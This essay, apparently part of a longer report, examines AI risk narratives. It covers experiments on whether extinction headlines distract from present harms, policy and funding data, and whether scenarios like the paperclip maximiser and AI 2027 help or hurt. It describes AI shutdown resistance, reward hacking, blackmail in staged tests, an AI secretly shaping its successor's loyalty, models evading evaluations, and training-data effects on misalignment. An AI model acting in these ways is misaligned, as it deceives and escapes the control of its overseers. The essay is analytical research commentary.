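*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800 different people.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, the ratings covered whether AI could cause each outcome,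 how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

The table compares people who read the catastrophic headlines with the control group. A negative number for an immediate harm would suggest that the headlines distracted readers from it. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

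| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, catastrophic | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, catastrophic | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, immediate | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
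| Impact, immediate | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about AI catastrophes made people think AI was more capable of causing one. In most comparisons, these headlines also slightly raised concern about immediate harms, though only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read.

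One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P-value just above the usual significance threshold. The third experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, calculated from its unadjusted P-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans who answered the questions in that form.

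The way the questions were asked may have affected the results, though. In the second experiment each person rated one statement of each kind, and in the third everyone rated all of them. Rating statements about bias, misinformation and lost jobs reminds people of the problems that the five headlines about extinction they just read might have pushed out of mind. Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that one compelling scenario inhibits others was about what comes to mind unprompted, which these surveys didn't measure. The surveys also measured opinions straight after a single reading, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

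The experiments also did not test the subjects that matter for driverless cars. None of the headlines described a forced choice between victims, and the immediate harms were social ones such as bias. A reader who still worries about biased hiring software after reading about extinction might lose interest in braking software after reading about a runaway car. Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer-robot films does not test this either, since it measured support for autonomous weapons rather than concern about issues the films might have displaced.

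### From readers to institutions

An editor with only one AI reporter has to choose which stories to cover, even though readers can worry about two things at once. If that reporter files 100 stories a year and switches 20 of them from faulty products to human extinction, readers might still tell pollsters that they care about faulty products as much as before. But they would know less about those products, and a company with a faulty product would face fewer questions.

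Legislators and foundations have similar limits, and they respond to lobbyists, donors and each other as well as to the public. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

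The British summit in November 2023 is the clearest case of an institution with limited room on its agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had announced this emphasis in advance, saying that existing international processes were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses. Catastrophic risk therefore took most of the agenda, but it is doubtful that it displaced other subjects, because without the fear of catastrophe there might have been no summit. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as safety.

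Google searches don't show a general loss of interest in present harms either. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Adjusted for general interest in AI, searches about copyright were somewhat lower in weeks with more searches about existential risk, while searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, were somewhat higher. For most other topics, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. A lawsuit or a new product can move several of these figures at once, so searches are a crude measure.

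The newest count of policy attention comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They used a collection of 684 federal documents about AI, both proposed and enacted, with their last major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model had scored each document on whether it mentioned each of 24 risks and whether it set out detailed measures against them. One document can appear in several rows here:

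| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Almost seven times as many documents mention unreliable AI, the category closest to ordinary engineering failure, as mention AI that pursues its own goals. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of rogue machines has taken over federal policy. Critics could fairly reply that discrimination, pollution and bad jobs still get little attention. But if anything displaced those subjects in these documents, it was more likely security and reliability than catastrophe. The "dangerous capabilities" row complicates this a little, because it includes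 some routes to catastrophe, such as AI that helps people develop weapons.

The count has serious limits as a test of displacement. A failed bill counts as much as an executive order, and the collection leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention to discrimination fell when attention to extinction rose in 2023. A mention may also mean very little, since only 27% of the documents that raise unreliability set out detailed measures against it.

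### Following the money

Direct funding for work on machine dilemmas was small. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities for work on moral reasoning in robots. One of their examples was a robot medic that comes across an injured marine while delivering urgent medicine to a hospital. In 2017 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave a team led by a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell about $550,000 to study ethical algorithms for driverless cars, including how the cars should behave in unavoidable crashes.

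General Motors, by comparison, spent more than $10 billion on Cruise between 2016 and 2024, an average of about one NSF grant every four hours. That total covers everything from salaries to cars and does not show how much went to safety, but if even 1% did, the company spent about 180 times as much on safety as the NSF spent on that project. Uber had no safety division in 2018, and this was certainly not because philosophers had diverted money from safety.

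Much larger sums have gone to work on catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for this work in 2024, but that is the year the press reported the gift. The money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, donated in 2021, two years before the extinction statement. It is a single endowment that the institute can spend over many years, so it isn't comparable to an annual budget.

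Foundations continued to fund work on AI's present harms as talk of extinction grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, as the British summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period. In October 2025 a coalition that included several of the same foundations pledged $500 million over five years to steer AI towards the public's interests. The two pledges may overlap, so they can't safely be added together.

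These figures make it very unlikely that funding for present harms collapsed, but it might have grown faster without the attention to catastrophic risk. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the extinction statement. Ford and Buterin also have different interests. If Buterin had never heard of catastrophic risk, he might have given his cryptocurrency to medical research or kept it, and there is no reason to suppose he would have funded audits of hiring software.

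Several of the other scenarios had no budget to compare. Sibarium's question about the slur cost nothing to ask, and Emil Michael's missile question took up only the time of the people arguing about it. If such questions displaced anything, it was meeting time and news coverage, which funding records don't include.

The NSF grant is a better test, because the agency had a limited budget and other applicants. To find out whether the philosophers displaced engineers, someone would need to check whether the same programme rejected any proposals that year on a known fault, such as software that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions, but the NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects.

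## Whether dramatic scenarios help or harm work on catastrophic risk

Engineers can study accident reports to learn why cars hit pedestrians. No such record exists for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, and the first case would come too late to learn from. People who work on catastrophic risk can study near misses and small failures, but they still need a scenario to argue that a small failure could grow into a very large one.

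A philosopher may use these scenarios to explain how a harmless-looking goal could lead to disaster, a tester to find out what a particular system does, and a campaigner to persuade the public or a government. An objection to one use may not apply to another. For example, a scenario with an absurd detail can still explain a risk, even though the detail may well stop it from persuading a senator.

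### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known explanatory scenario comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a machine far more intelligent than any human has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine bears people no malice, but it could make more paperclips without them. Bostrom explained in an interview quoted in *Instrumental convergence* that people might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips.

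Suppose the machine makes a million paperclips a day and its owners plan to switch it off in ten days. If it cooperates, it makes 10 million. If it resists and wins, it runs for ten years and makes 3.65 billion. Even if a failed attempt means immediate shutdown, resisting produces more paperclips on average if its chance of success is above about 0.27% (10 ÷ 3,650). The same reasoning works for almost any goal, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

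Like Thomson's trolley cases, Bostrom's example holds other things fixed to isolate one factor. If a machine can cause a disaster without malice, then malice isn't necessary for disaster. The goal also has to be dull. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips work as the goal because nobody is likely to build a machine that pursues it and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike a goal such as curing cancer, which might make readers side with the machine.

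Bostrom has said that he doesn't expect the paperclip maximiser scenario to happen. An article from *The Economist*, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *Frankenstein’s paperclips*, called it "apparently silly" but took its serious point to be that an AI need not have human-like motives. Objecting that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser doesn't answer that point. A better objection is that the story assumes a machine with enormous power, a single fixed goal and no effective safeguards. It shows what could follow from those conditions, but not how likely they are.

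### A cleaning robot instead of an apocalypse

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley deliberately chose a humbler example. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that nobody needs extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss AI accidents, and that using them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They asked what could go wrong with a robot that cleans an office:

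- **Side effects.** It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns points for seeing no mess, so it covers its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but not a dropped phone, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
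- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean on a factory floor, and some of what it learned is dangerous in an office.

The first two are small versions of Bostrom's problem, since the robot does exactly what its instructions reward and someone else is harmed. Researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still work on them, and could run experiments instead of arguing about the future. In December 2016, OpenAI described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It kept crashing and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. The next year, DeepMind researchers turned several of the problems into simple games on a grid. Each game had a hidden score for what the designers wanted, so the researchers could measure how far the agent's behaviour departed from their intentions.

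The example of the cleaning robot with covered cameras has a direct successor in tests of language models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an exercise with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A correct program fails these tests, but a model can still get full marks by writing a program that exits before any test runs.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the modest example of a cleaning robot, which doesn't know when somebody is testing it and has no reason to lie to its owner. Later researchers returned to more dramatic scenarios partly to study AI systems that might recognize a test or have a reason to lie. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, now runs Anthropic, which wrote the blackmail test.

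### *AI 2027* in Washington

In April 2025, a group led by former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the opposite approach in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. One of the company's systems, Agent-4, secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself. In one ending the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people survive.

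Kokotajlo and colleagues said they wanted to predict the future accurately, not recommend a course of action. They made the scenario as specific as they could because claims about the future are often too vague to check, and they planned to offer prizes for the best alternatives. The first priority of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, is to get the ideas right, and its second is to explain them engagingly to a wide audience.

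Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President J.D. Vance read the story. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Campaigners also used the story's date. In April, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used the prospect of a crisis to promote national security audits of advanced AI, which the group had already proposed.

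Other dramatic stories came up at a congressional hearing that June (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, transcript, 2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called this a "wake-up call for Congress" and said he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require advanced AI to follow human values and human laws. Representative Neal Dunn asked Anthropic's Jack Clark whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark said it shouldn't, because American companies do such research and publish it.

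These scenarios clearly got officials' attention, but showing that any of them changed a law is much harder. They also didn't keep ordinary failures off the agenda. In the same opening statement, Krishnamoorthi described a therapy chatbot that had approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, and praised an Illinois bill to ban such products.

People who tell a frightening story also can't control what listeners conclude from it. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members, and concluded that America had to win the race with China. Representative Ritchie Torres wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. In *AI 2027*, that kind of race leads to extinction.

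### The cost in credibility

Critics say that these scenarios make serious risks sound like science fiction. The Russian ambassador made this objection to *Slaughterbots*, and science fiction comes up even in friendlier settings. One of the opening questions in Kokotajlo's *New York Times* interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), was when Skynet would be fully operational.

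Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had posed the school-bus dilemma in 2012, objected to *AI 2027* more forcefully. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was annoyed when Kokotajlo moved his forecast later. He also thought such stories were practically marketing for AI companies, because investors who believe superhuman AI is imminent will pay to own part of it.

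The complaint about the date in "AI 2027" is only partly fair. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and leaves the remaining 47% for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median is 2030. Putting the most likely year in the title made it memorable, but also meant the forecast would seem to have failed if nothing happened in 2027.

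Marcus also wrote that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive this decade, a prediction that now looks premature. In September 2026, Kokotajlo estimated about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. Two months later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

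A story about imminent superintelligence may well help AI companies raise money, whatever its authors intend. But in July 2026 the same group proposed something the companies would find much less welcome: an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with AI companies open about everything except the models themselves.

Events that September suggest that officials may respond more to who is speaking than to the quality of the story. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had given up his equity to leave Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Coxon's warning contained no story, but it followed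 a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies, so the warning alone doesn't explain the response.

The warning also put some people off. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that when people came with such extreme predictions, it usually "undermines their credibility". The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from studying the subject at length. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

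By the end of the month, Kokotajlo had real events to describe. His statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), relied on the attack on Hugging Face instead of the fictional Agent-4. He complained that METR, an independent evaluator, had got only six days on OpenAI's premises and permission to investigate only one of several incidents. He still used fiction to illustrate the point, comparing these limits to inspecting Jurassic Park after a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

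### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Most of the famous stories build towards a takeover, and some researchers worry that this makes people watch for the wrong thing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, doubted that catastrophe would look like a malicious machine suddenly seizing power. He described a society that gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies raise customers' stated satisfaction without improving their lives. As AI takes over more of this work, people understand less of what is happening and gradually lose the ability to correct it. Christiano thought a sudden breakdown could follow, but only after years of this.

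The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a true existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock that it once could have. People usually treat these smaller harms as matters of ethics or social policy. If she is right, some of the people who argued in 2023 about whether talk of extinction distracted from present harms were discussing different stages of the same process.

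*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of control. Governments, companies and cultures have to serve people to some extent because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI increasingly replaces people in these roles, institutions and cultures have less reason to serve them, even if no AI turns hostile and no single breakthrough occurs.

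Such a decline would be hard to notice. Suppose the share of important decisions that a person really examines falls by 10% a year. It drops to 35% of its original level after ten years and 12% after twenty, but each year looks much like the one before. The decline would not trigger a warning system designed to detect a rogue AI copying itself.

This criticism seems fair to the films and to any safety plan that prepares only for a revolt, but less fair to *AI 2027*, in which people hand over more and more of their work to AIs before anything violent happens. Kokotajlo similarly told the Senate that the people at an AI company might become like the board of a firm whose employees are all AIs. The two kinds of catastrophe could also be connected, since a sudden takeover is much easier if people have stopped checking what AIs do.

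Gradual accounts are scenarios too, and they have their own weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people steadily lose power. There may also be no obvious point at which the prediction has failed. Breaking such an account into stages can make it easier to check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this with a flowchart in which capable AI spreads through the economy, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. An economist can look for evidence at each stage, and a government could interrupt the sequence by giving people another source of income. This is much closer to how a safety engineer would treat a hazard than a dramatic story about a battle with machines is.

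### Ordinary safety practice

Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main alternative to it, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that an AI's danger depends less on its intelligence than on how much power people give it. They expected organisations to hand over power slowly, probably over decades, and to use familiar precautions such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs.

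"AI as Normal Technology" tests the paperclip story on a smaller case, a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot follows the instruction too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner will switch it off and send it back. The paper argues that a machine with so little common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory or anything larger.

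This is a good reply to worries about a powerful but foolish machine, but a weaker one to worries about a machine that understands what people want and behaves well while they are watching. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the models behind the attack on Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The slow timetable is also least reassuring inside the AI companies, which don't have to wait for cautious customers to adopt their products. Kokotajlo said that AI already writes almost all of these companies' code.

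The practical advice is much sounder than the timetable. Properly sealing the test environment, an ordinary precaution, would have kept Anthropic's models out of other companies' systems that summer. Kokotajlo's first recommendation to the Senate was greater transparency, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also want. His other proposal, which went further than theirs, was that the leading companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to perhaps 10%.

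Ordinary precautions also depend on someone first imagining the risk. An auditor won't check whether an AI is trying to influence its successor unless someone has thought of that possibility, and *AI 2027* is one possible source of the idea.

### Stories in the training data

Another objection to dramatic scenarios is that stories about hostile AI might make real AI hostile, because language models learn from internet text that includes science fiction, safety research and *AI 2027*. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

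In an early test reported in January 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating to earn rewards but did not show it cheating. The models became more likely to flatter users and cheat, although standard further training removed the worst of this behavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with text about menacing non-human characters such as the computer HAL. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in the documents given to one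 model and well in those given to the other.

They then asked 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. Claude had written these from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question, based on the Agent-4 plot, asks whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503. The figures show how often each model picked the bad option before any training as an assistant:

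| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, and none on situations they did not cover. Random choice would pick the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The good examples had a very large effect that carried over to new situations. Removing text improved the results, but the improvement is hard to interpret because Tice and colleagues removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with hostile discussion.

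Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training, of the kind used to turn a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on good examples. The model given extra bad examples throughout its initial training behaved better than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Adding the bad examples only near the end of that initial training, however, left a lasting increase in bad choices.

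These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. Their test is also a set of forced choices, which may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has a task and tools. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a post about the same work, they add that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier behaviour, whether good or bad.

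Anthropic has found a similar effect on behaviour in staged scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction. They trained an experimental model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary but difficult conversations and none specifically about blackmail. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. These experiments show that training on good stories can reduce misbehaviour, but they don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail.

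A model can also learn bad habits from stories with no AI in them. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When trained on only the harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The model also learned more from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. If the same is true of ordinary training, stories about killer robots may do less harm than stories about pleasant, helpful people who act on a grudge.

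These experiments used concentrated doses of text, often late in training, so they probably exaggerate the effect of a few famous stories among trillions of words. Documents also don't always change behaviour much. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely if it later learned to cheat on programming tests, but they didn't. The AI Futures Project thinks early training on internet text is a "minority influence" and that later training matters much more. Its staff wrote one of the stories, so they have an interest in that answer, and Tice and colleagues' results support it only in part. Later training more than cancelled the effect of bad examples spread throughout early training, but it left a wide gap between the model that started with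 ordinary text and the one whose early training included good examples.

The evidence gives developers a reason to add good examples and improve later training, but writers have little reason to stop describing dangers. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing all mention of the danger worked much less well than adding good examples. Those examples were dramatic too, and many showed an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it.

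Publicity causes a more practical problem for testers. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the blackmail study, so the models couldn't have read about it. A newer model may have seen the story, the news coverage and the arguments about both, and if it behaves well, it may be because it recognised the test. The wide publicity that campaigners want therefore makes a scenario less useful for testing. Developers can get around this by publishing one example and keeping a larger private set with different characters, settings and temptations.
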